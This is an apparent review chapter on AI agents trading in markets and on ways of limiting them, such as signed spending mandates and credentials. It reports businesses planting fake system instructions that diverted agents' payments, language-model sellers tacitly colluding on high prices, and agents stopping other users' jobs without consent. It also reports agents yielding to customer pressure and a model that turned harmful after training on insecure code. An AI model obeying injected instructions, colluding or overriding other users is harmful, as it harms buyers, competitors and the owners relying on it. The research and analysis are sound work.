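In a third job, a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. Single agents built on five models did both in 83% to 97% of cases, provided each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. Recent models can evidently handle such trade-offs well when one agent has the facts and can act on them. In a market, an agent has to find the facts itself, often by asking someone who is trying to make a sale.

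### Search and choice in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market with an agent for every customer and every business. A customer's agent can search a catalogue, exchange messages with businesses, and pay for a proposal one of them has sent. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, all of them invented.

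Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as parking. The measure of success is

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer's dishes cost $12 on average, so that the right meal is worth $24. A restaurant with parking that charges $11 gives a utility of 13. One without parking that charges $9 gives −9, because the customer has paid and still lacks what they needed. An agent that compares only menus and prices will often choose the second.

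When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total utility possible. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through results. The leading commercial models still beat a rule that always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, which shows that their agents learned something useful by asking about the other features.

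Longer lists of results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent with stable preferences should not do worse with more options, since it can ignore those it doesn't need. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses filled the agents' contexts and brought in poor offers early. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the decline looks like a failure of ability that better models or settings could remove.

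Poor early offers matter because the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Across the models, they accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues calculate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. It is less clear whether this harmed customers. The three businesses were identical in a companion test on the order of search results, and if they were identical here too, the first offer was as good as any. But an agent that pays before the other offers arrive cannot compare them. It reacts to an event when its goal requires a comparison, and Wooldridge considered this balance between reactivity and pro-activeness hard to strike. If real shopping agents behave this way, businesses will gain more from replying faster than from lowering their prices.

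The experimenters also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some claimed awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others included text, disguised as a system instruction, telling visiting agents to buy from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. These agents lacked control over their internal state, the part of autonomy that Castelfranchi wanted to protect with a filter on beliefs. The difference between models suggests that more capable models resist manipulation better. However, the businesses in this market never learned from failure, whereas a real seller would have reason to try another trick when one stopped working.

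### Bidding for work

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, had agents sell their labour. In their simulation, AI-Work, an agent spends each round either bidding for jobs or training to improve its skills. The platform ranks bids by reputation and price, with some random variation. Apart from that variation, the score is

score = reputation^0.6 × (bid ÷ budget)^−0.4.

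An agent with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for 90% of the client's budget scores about 0.77. One with a reputation of 0.5 that asks for 55% scores about 0.84 and will usually get the job.

Eight language models competed against two fixed rules over 100 rounds, with 16 jobs in each round and at most three per agent. Under the "specialist" rule, an agent follows a set order of tasks and asks for 90% of the budget. Under the "greedy" rule, an agent goes for the jobs with the largest budgets and asks for 80%. The table gives averages over ten runs for four of the models and both rules.

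| Agent | Market share | Winning bid, as a share of budget | Win rate | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 92.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 58.9% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 52.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 18.6% | 0% |
| Specialist rule | 7.1% | 91% | 33.7% | 20.8% |
| Greedy rule | 5.2% | 80% | 21.9% | 11.1% |

Seven of the eight models beat both rules. GPT-OSS-120B bid so low that it won nearly everything it bid on, yet it earned only about 3% more than GPT-5, which won far less often at higher prices. Llama 4 Maverick did worse than either rule because it did not keep to a consistent plan from round to round, which is a failure of pro-activeness. Agents prompted to consider their own skills, their rivals and the long term won 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts. A gap that a prompt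 can narrow that much is probably one of ability. These figures measure only business sense, because a formula based on a hidden skill level determined how well each agent did its work.

Chiu and colleagues then changed the market's rules. When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, prices kept falling, and agents trained less. When pay depended on the quality of the work, they trained more. Agents with a stable preference for income would respond the same way to both changes. People in online labour markets also bid lower in open auctions. These effects come from incentives, so there is little reason to expect better models to remove them.

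Chiu and colleagues filled the market with 100 agents that acted at random and let each take many jobs at once. Work became concentrated among the agents with the best reputations. The Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one agent has everything, was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. The agents did no reasoning, so this pattern came from the market's rules, as with Gode and Sunder's random traders.

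In AI-Work, the platform chooses the winning bid and the client pays automatically. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) left both decisions to the agents. Its 25 agents, built on five models, traded real tasks such as data analysis and document editing. An agent could not do its own tasks and had to hire another through sealed bids. After inspecting the work, the buyer had to pay half the agreed price and could decide whether to pay the rest.

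A buyer that cared only about money and never expected to meet the seller again would always keep the second half of the payment. These agents met repeatedly and could see each other's payment records, which gave them a reason to pay. Liu and colleagues found that trade created value but that disputes over payment persisted. Agents also gradually became mainly buyers or mainly sellers and formed pairs that hired each other. This is social ability in the stricter sense, since each agent needed the cooperation of another with its own budget to protect.

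### Trade without economic instructions

In all the experiments described so far, the agents are told that they are in a market. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked whether agents would trade without being told to. They put six identical agents, all running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model, into a world lasting 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus another 0.08 with every call to its model. An agent that ran out of energy was eliminated. Agents could create new energy only by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. They could also send messages, vote and give energy away, but had no instructions about whether or why to do so.

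The agents made 86 transfers of energy in 12 such worlds, though in two of them they made none. Thirty-four of the transfers went to an agent that had too little energy for the next daily charge, and in 30 of these cases the recipient was still active after the charge. Some transfers were loans. An agent that valued only its own energy would not make gifts, but it might help another that could return the favour. These agents' preferences are hard to determine because nobody assigned them any.

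In half of the 12 worlds, the agents elected one agent to hand out the puzzles. In the other half, they held the same election, but the software assigned the puzzles at random regardless of who won. Agents promised each other access to work ten times in the first group and never in the second, where the winner had no work to give. Work and energy were also shared less equally when the winner controlled the puzzles. A theory of incentives would predict this, whatever the agents' preferences.

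Zhang and Shang also ran one world without any puzzles. Its agents sent 83 messages but made no transfers, and the researchers conclude from this that exchange needs productive work. A single world is weak evidence for that conclusion. A separate limit on model calls also removed all six agents while they still had energy, so none of them needed a gift to stay in the world.

In four other worlds, energy was only a displayed number, and running out of it had no effect. The agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. But they still contested elections, promised access to work 36 times and traded votes for access five times. The drop in transfers makes sense if energy was only a means of staying active. Stable preferences don't explain as easily why the agents kept competing for work that no longer had any benefit. The models may have been reproducing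 political behavior described in their training data.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied the same question for language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they asked whether the models would charge more than the competitive price, whether they would do so without anyone instructing or intending them to collude, and by what mechanism.

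*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which, every period, each seller's model reads the raw record of recent periods, including its rival's prices, and sets one price. These sellers can keep prices high when their products differ somewhat, so that a seller charging slightly more does not lose all its customers.

Bichler and colleagues tried the same design with identical products, where everyone buys from the cheapest seller. Suppose two sellers have costs of $10 per item, both charge $20, and 100 customers divide evenly between them. Each earns $500. If one drops its price to $19, it takes every customer and earns $900 until the other responds. Such undercutting usually drives prices down towards cost. This happened with most ordinary learning programs, but the language-model sellers kept their prices high.

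However, the result depended on how the experimenters connected the model to the market. In another version, the model saw only a summary of past results every 25 periods and gave a probability for each possible price. The software then used those probabilities to draw prices until the next update. When two such sellers competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. In some mixed markets, one seller set a high price and the other stayed just below it. The first occasionally cut its price to win back customers for a while.

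All these sellers pursued profit, so their preferences cannot explain why prices were high in one version and low in the other. The theory of repeated games cannot explain it either, because it allows both outcomes and does not predict which will occur. The two versions differed in the sellers' percepts and the form of their actions. As with Calvano's programs, the high prices resemble social ability in the stricter sense, although the sellers exchanged no messages.

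Differences between sellers can weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, while pairs that differed did so less. A check with GPT-5-mini showed the same tendency. A difference in model size alone did not prevent collusion, because the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one could follow. The number of sellers probably matters too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most of this research covers markets with two firms, although theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms.

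Sellers can also coordinate on things other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms selling several goods divided the markets among themselves, again without communicating. High prices earn the sellers more, so a more capable model has no incentive to abandon them and may find them sooner.

### A shop run by an agent

Simulations leave out much of what makes commerce difficult, including customers who cause trouble for fun. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit. It decided what to stock, set prices and answered customers, while staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work.

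Claudius lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to people who pressed for them. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

We would not expect this behaviour from an agent with a stable preference for profit. A wish to please whoever was writing would explain most of it, and Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. But that wish does not explain why the agent failed to sell the soft drink, since the sale would have pleased the customer and made $85. In that case the agent seems simply to have failed to pursue its goal.

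Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic added better tools and made Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Because the model, tools and procedures all changed, the trial cannot show how much each contributed, though Anthropic considered the procedures among the most important changes.

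It also gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

Both agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later until somebody told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also accepted an employee's claim, made without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. Not knowing an obscure law is a failure of ability, but eagerness to please may last longer because developers have good commercial reasons to train assistants to be agreeable.

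Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

### Bargaining for other people's belongings

Claudius mostly dealt with people, whereas the agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) bargained with each other over real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in ordinary English, with no set procedure, and could not consult the people they represented.

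The researchers ran the same market four times. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the Opus runs was real, and the participants later exchanged the goods their agents had traded in it. The agents in that run made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

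In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Anthropic also estimates from all four runs that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates could be somewhat too high if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

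The owners' preferences were the same in every run, so preferences alone would not predict the gap. It reflects ability, but newer models would not necessarily remove it, because people whose agents are weaker than others' will still get worse deals even if every agent improves. They may not notice, since participants gave deals by Opus agents an average rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

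In Project Deal, instructions made less difference than the model. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not sell significantly more often or buy for significantly less. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices from the start. In the Kasbah marketplace of 1996, a user's choice between an "anxious" and a "frugal" buyer made a large difference to the price of a mug. Kasbah users controlled the bargaining strategy directly, rather than describing a style and leaving the strategy to the model as Project Deal users did.

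The short interviews also left the agents without some of the information they needed. One person's agent bought a snowboard identical to one they already had. Better bargaining would not have prevented this, because the agent lacked information about what its owner already had. The participants were also friendly colleagues spending the company's money, so the trial is a poor guide to how agents would perform against firms that try to exploit them.

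### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

If every user has an agent, those agents will also compete for things that are not for sale, such as appointments or computing time. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent serving all users with a team of agents, one per user, that could send messages. The table gives the share of the best possible value for the computing budget and the program corrections, and for the clinic the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the displaced patient unbooked.

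| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Program corrections | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Program corrections | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic appointments | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

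Economists would expect self-interested agents to take too much from a shared budget, and some agents did something similar. Those running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with such interference usually had higher total scores, so judging the agents only by group success would have favored it.

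Many agents had the opposite problem and did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. This is a failure of pro-activeness, since an agent with any stable preference for getting the user's work done would be expected to at least attempt it.

Agents also fell short on reactivity in a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had entered its context before it committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. Orders honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had the message in its context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it did not. A check that made agents read their messages before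 committing helped considerably, so much of this failure came from the software around the model.

The single agent sees every request, can act on all of them and has no particular user to favour. The experiments do not fully separate these advantages, but adding a lead agent with no user of its own improved the computing teams at every size. This suggests that part of the trouble was that no agent had the job of setting priorities. Communication alone did not solve the problem. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages than with them, 81% against 69.5% in comparable trials, though they could still read shared patient notes.

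Agents that reason alike can also interfere with one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, they completed 6.00 on average when all nine had the same information, and 5.12 when the prompt also included a number that was the same for everyone. When each agent received a different number, the average rose to 7.25. The overall share of requests for the most popular option was almost the same with shared and different numbers, but with different numbers the agents no longer tended to make the same choice at the same time. In Wooldridge's terms, identical agents with identical percepts tend to select the same action, so a group may need its members to perceive different things.

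### Teams that share a goal

A group of agents can do worse than one agent even when their interests don't conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model and working towards the same goals. In the main task, the teams had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

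The team could not meet both targets. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if no healthy patient is treated. The program's design therefore shows how its makers weighed missed cases against money.

Some models struck a different balance in teams than alone, which a model with stable preferences would not do. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, wrote programs that caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the programs the model wrote alone. The drop was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

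Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others in the group. Each programmer had one part of the program to write. Teams tested the whole program less often than a single agent did, noticed dangerous results less often, and were less likely to fix those they noticed. Statistically, these three behaviours account for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. This is good evidence, although another Claude model labelled the behaviours already knowing each run's final result.

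An agent that keeps to its assigned part is following instructions, which is usually what its owner wants. The failure comes from how the manager divided the work, so more capable agents would not necessarily prevent it. The teams matched single agents again when one agent had authority over the safety of the whole program and there was a written safety specification.

The pattern across models was different in a second task, a program that recommends news articles. The gap in how well the models kept out misinformation was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other four. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on this task. Someone who had tested only single agents could not have predicted either result, and even someone who had tested a Mythos Preview team on the news task would have had little warning of how it would handle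 sepsis.

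## Limiting what an agent in a market can see, decide and do

The agents in these experiments went wrong at different points in their cycle. Some obeyed a seller's fake instructions, some lost sight of profit, and some accepted an offer too soon. Describing an agent as something that perceives, reasons and acts is useful here because an owner can set a limit at each point: the information that reaches the agent, the objective it works towards, and the actions that take effect. Social ability adds a fourth point, where an owner can restrict whom the agent deals with and what it tells them.

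### What reaches the agent

An agent can't give away information it never received. In 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases made by agents. Under the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shopping agent has no access to sensitive card data. A separate company, the credential provider, looks after the card and issues a token for a particular order. If a web page tricks the agent into sending a stranger everything in its context, that data won't include the card number.

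Card numbers are easy to withhold, because an agent doesn't need one to choose a laptop. Other data is more useful to the agent, but sharing it is risky. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, observe that an assistant with access to its user's schedule, browsing history and location can give more tailored help but raises greater privacy concerns. A list of everything its owner had at home would have stopped the agent in Project Deal from buying a duplicate snowboard, but a seller who got hold of that list could learn a great deal about the owner.

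An owner can also filter the offers that reach the agent, for instance by letting it search only approved shops. This keeps out some dishonest sellers and shortens the list the agent chooses from, which helps because most models in Magentic Marketplace chose worse from long lists than from short ones. But a filter also removes good offers. It could at least let all safety recalls through, as Guardian's filter let through all critical readings.

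### The objective and the record

Yang and Zhai write that AI agents learn and decide by optimising objectives that people designate, which suggests that an owner can control an agent by choosing the right objective. Hadfield and Koh are less hopeful, because developers can't write a complete objective and, even after specifying a reward, can't be sure what the trained model is optimising. They mention a model that began recommending a hired assassin to users with marital problems after developers trained it to write insecure code.

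Yang and Zhai claim that anyone with access to a model's parameters will find its decisions "largely predictable and reproducible". Reproducing a decision is easier than predicting one. Someone with the same model, inputs and random numbers can run it again and get the same purchase, but this doesn't tell them how the model will respond to an offer nobody has tried yet. Calvano and colleagues had the same difficulty with their much simpler pricing programs.

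A more modest way to control the objective is to check that the agent has understood it. Before an AP2 agent buys something in its user's absence, it has to repeat back its understanding of what to buy, and the user has to confirm this, for example with a fingerprint. This catches some misunderstandings before the purchase, but not a preference that neither of them mentioned. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The agent could repeat "close to the main stage" word for word and still differ from the user on what counts as close. Hadfield and Koh ask when an agent should fill such gaps itself and when it should defer to a person, but they leave the question open.

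AP2 produces signed documents that show what the user approved and what the agent bought, which are useful evidence if there is a dispute afterwards. They don't show why the agent chose that item. To find out, somebody would also have to keep the agent's context, including its messages and search results. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this kind of record-keeping creates risks of surveillance. Checking that an agent treats people consistently, for example, probably requires storing and comparing its past dealings.

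### Signed spending limits

An owner who tells an agent to spend no more than $800 has put the limit in the agent's context, where a persuasive seller can argue with it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* puts the limit in a signed document, called a mandate, that other companies check. A purchase in the user's absence goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One sets out what it may buy and the other how it may pay.
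2. A screen that no language model controls shows both to the user, who approves them. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, a code that lets others verify the agent's signature, so a different agent can't use it.
3. The agent finds a suitable item, and the shop signs the order, including the price.
4. The agent prepares "closed" mandates for this one order and signs them with its own key.
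5. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a token. The shop checks the order in the same way and starts the payment.
6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts, which say whether the purchase succeeded.

In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 can work with, the shop signs the order. The shopper's platform then signs a document that contains the shop's signature, so any later change to the price leaves evidence.

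AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets out the limits a user can sign, including a price range, a list of permitted sellers, a range of dates, a total budget, and how often the agent may pay. In its example, the cap is $200, the agent pays $199 to the one permitted seller, and the authorisation lasts an hour. The credential provider only has to compare two numbers and look up a name. A budget takes more work because somebody has to keep a running total. If the agent has spent $950 of a $1,000 budget, a further payment of $60 must fail.

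These checks have to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. That protects them from clever arguments, but code can check only what somebody has defined. AP2 therefore requires anyone who adds a new type of limit to supply a procedure for evaluating it. The $1,000 cap on concert tickets needs no further definition, but "close to the main stage" would need a seating plan and an agreed distance. A shop that can't tell whether an order fits the request can ask the user to come back and approve it, though the tickets may sell out in the meantime.

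An agent can stay within its spending cap and still make a purchase its owner never authorised. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote from another seller, the original approval doesn't cover it. A cap would still allow the purchase, while a list of permitted sellers would block it and the company would miss the saving unless someone approved the change.

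### Autonomy as a capability and as a right

Yang and Zhai separate two meanings of autonomy that are easy to confuse when setting such limits. Autonomy as a capability is the knowledge and experience that allow an agent to make sound decisions with little oversight. Autonomy as a right is the authority to allocate resources and carry out decisions independently. A firm that upgrades its agent to a better model increases the agent's capability at once, but its authority stays the same until someone extends it. The firm might give a very capable agent a $50 cap for its first month, while a careless firm might give a weak agent the company card. Yang and Zhai add that people who grant this authority implicitly accept accountability for what the agent does, although legal responsibility is more complicated.

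They treat an agent's choice as optimisation under constraints. The agent looks for the action with the highest expected utility, but only among the actions it has the resources and authority to take. Let A be the set of all actions, and C the smaller set that remains once the owner has imposed limits. Then

highest expected utility in C ≤ highest expected utility in A,

because the best action in C is also available in A. Yang and Zhai conclude that limited autonomy may lead to worse decisions, and that people have to balance the quality of decisions against safety.

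The inequality is about the best action available, which the agent may not take. An agent that misjudges its options may do better for its owner with fewer of them. The inequality also assumes that nobody else responds to the limit, but in the earlier negotiation between two programs, an artificially low limit got the buyer a better price.

A spending cap can therefore save or lose money, depending on what it blocks. Suppose a firm's agent buys laptops one at a time:

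- It can always get a $780 laptop that is worth $850 to the firm, a gain of $70.
- On most occasions it also finds a better one for $840 that is worth $1,000, a gain of $160.
- On the other occasions it finds one for $950 that the seller advertises as worth $1,200. The agent believes this, but the laptop is worth only $600 to the firm, a loss of $350.

Without a limit, the agent always buys the more expensive laptop. A cap of $800 blocks both the bad purchase and the good one, so the agent always buys the $780 laptop. The firm can instead require staff approval for anything over $800, which costs $20 in staff time. If approval is refused, the agent buys the $780 laptop. The table assumes that the bad offer appears 20% of the time.

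| Rule | Average gain per laptop |
|---|---|
| No limit | $58 |
| Cap of $800 | $70 |
| Approval above $800, by someone who checks carefully | $122 |
| Approval above $800, by someone who always says yes | $38 |

The cap is better than no limit only if the bad offer appears more than about 18% of the time. At 10%, the agent would gain $109 on average without a cap, so the cap would cost the firm $39 per laptop. Approval works best in this example if the person checks, and worst if they don't. A cap of $900 would do even better, at $142, since it would block only the bad laptop. But the firm would need to know the prices in advance, and a dishonest seller who learned of the cap could charge $899.

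### Whom the agent deals with

Sellers can exploit a buyer's limit if they learn it, as the example of the leaked reservation price showed. AP2 partly protects against this by putting the cap in the mandate for the payment companies and giving the shop a separate mandate that describes the order. The agent may also disclose only the parts of a mandate that a company needs for its check. A shop that processes its own payments might still see the cap, but only after it has signed the price. But the protocol doesn't control what the agent writes while haggling. The owner could keep the cap from the agent, but the agent might then negotiate for things it can't buy.

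An agent also needs a way to tell honest sellers from dishonest ones. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose digital credentials, which work like licences or certificates. A marketplace signs a statement that a seller has completed its past sales. The seller's agent stores the statement and shows it to a buyer's agent, which verifies the signature and accepts the statement if it trusts the marketplace. This kind of credential would have helped against the invented awards in Magentic Marketplace, but it puts new sellers at a disadvantage, because an honest firm with no past sales cannot get one.

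Credentials need to belong to somebody, so Tomašev and colleagues would also give each agent a permanent identifier. Because making a new identifier can be very easy, one person could create a thousand agents to claim a thousand shares of something meant for everyone. To prevent this, they suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a real and unique person. One existing system scans people's irises, and another relies on connections to people it has already verified. Both exclude some honest users, such as those who refuse a scan or know nobody in the network. Regulators could go further and make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents.

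Shops and payment companies must also be able to read each other's documents. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a system for proving what a user authorised. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without coordination, protocols will represent consent and constraints differently. One company might then be unable to interpret a limit that another enforces.

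A shop that can identify an agent may still be unable to keep it out. Amazon had obtained a preliminary injunction that stopped Perplexity's AI tool from buying things on Amazon for its users, but a US appeals court lifted it in August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September. The ruling concerned only the preliminary injunction, so it did not settle the whole dispute.

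### Rules for a whole market

Owners can limit their own agents but not the combined effect of everyone's. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, therefore ask how to design the market itself. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with each other, and they classify such economies by origin and permeability. People can design an agent economy on purpose, or it can emerge as more agents come into use. Its permeability is the extent to which it and the human economy affect each other.

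Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading towards an unplanned, fully permeable agent economy, which would amount to agents taking part in the existing economy. At the other extreme, researchers could build a sealed market to test agents safely. Customers want real goods, so a market that stayed sealed would be useless to them. The practical choice is therefore how much to let pass between the market and the existing economy, and where.

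They argue for separation mainly because of speed. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to supervise them as they trade, and the limits have to be set beforehand. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as a warning of the harm that could spread from a permeable agent market to the wider economy. The crash also gives some support to automatic limits, since prices began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading.

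One way to separate the markets is to give agents their own currency, with some human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money. If the exchange converted at most $1 million a day, for example, owners couldn't all cash out at once when the agents' market collapsed, which would slow the spread of the trouble. They would still lose much of what they had put in, and the limit would also delay people who wanted their money for ordinary reasons. Tomašev and colleagues also note that no single firm or government controls how permeable the whole system is, because that depends on what everyone does. A platform that imposed strict limits by itself might lose business to others.

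They also propose rules for sharing scarce resources, such as computing power or access to data, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on fairness. Every user gets the same amount of agent currency, and their agents bid against each other. The outcome is fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 credits. Ann values an hour of computing at 80 and a dataset at 30, while Ben values the hour at 50 and the dataset at 70. Ann's agent buys the hour for 60, and Ben's buys the dataset for 50. Ann now has the hour and 40 credits, worth 120 to her, and Ben has the dataset and 50 credits, worth 120 to him. Neither would want to swap, because Ben's share would be worth only 80 to Ann and Ann's would be worth only 90 to Ben.

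Agents with equal budgets can still differ in how well they bid, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Agents in Project Deal also had equal budgets, but those using the stronger model got better prices. The proposal also needs another arrangement for people who have no agent or don't want one.

More ambitiously, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "mission economies", in which the market rewards agents for contributing to a public goal such as dealing with climate change. This again raises the problem of specifying objectives, on a larger scale. Agents might find ways to collect the reward without doing the work, and progress on one goal could set back another.

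Tomašev and colleagues propose that oversight agents enforce the rules at such speeds, backed by regulators who could revoke credentials and exclude offenders. But an oversight agent may share the weaknesses of the agents it watches, as Claudius's manager did. Nobody has yet run, at scale, the kind of agent economy that *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes, so how well its rules would work is unknown.

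### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", should not be built. They reviewed agent products and research, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control.

One reason to limit an agent is that it can make errors. A language model that gets a fact wrong in conversation misleads its reader, who may notice. If the model also chooses tools, the same error can lead it to choose the wrong one, and errors build on each other over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

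Misplaced trust makes this worse, because people give more access to a system they wrongly believe is safe. If a third party then hijacks the agent, it can use any confidential information it obtains to harm the user's finances or reputation and to find further victims. Mitchell and colleagues think the most serious danger is that a system free to write and run any code could override human control. They also reject the idea that agency is valuable enough in itself to offset these risks. Philosophers usually explain agency in terms of beliefs, desires and acting for reasons, and AI agents are not known to have such mental states.

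They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. One objection is that supervision makes an agent much less useful, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that an accurate system becomes more useful as its autonomy increases. In another of AP2's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If the price drops at three in the morning and rises again by breakfast, an agent that has to wait for approval will miss the lower price. Someone who has to approve hundreds of purchases for a firm may also stop reading them, and the firm would then be paying for ineffective supervision.

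The value at stake depends on what customers want from an agent. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey of fashion shoppers in the US and UK, in which only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions set in advance. Respondents most valued price alerts and comparisons between shops, which an agent can provide without spending anything. The survey covers one kind of shopping, and people may change their minds once they have used such agents. Firms that buy thousands of routine items probably have more to gain from letting an agent buy without approval.

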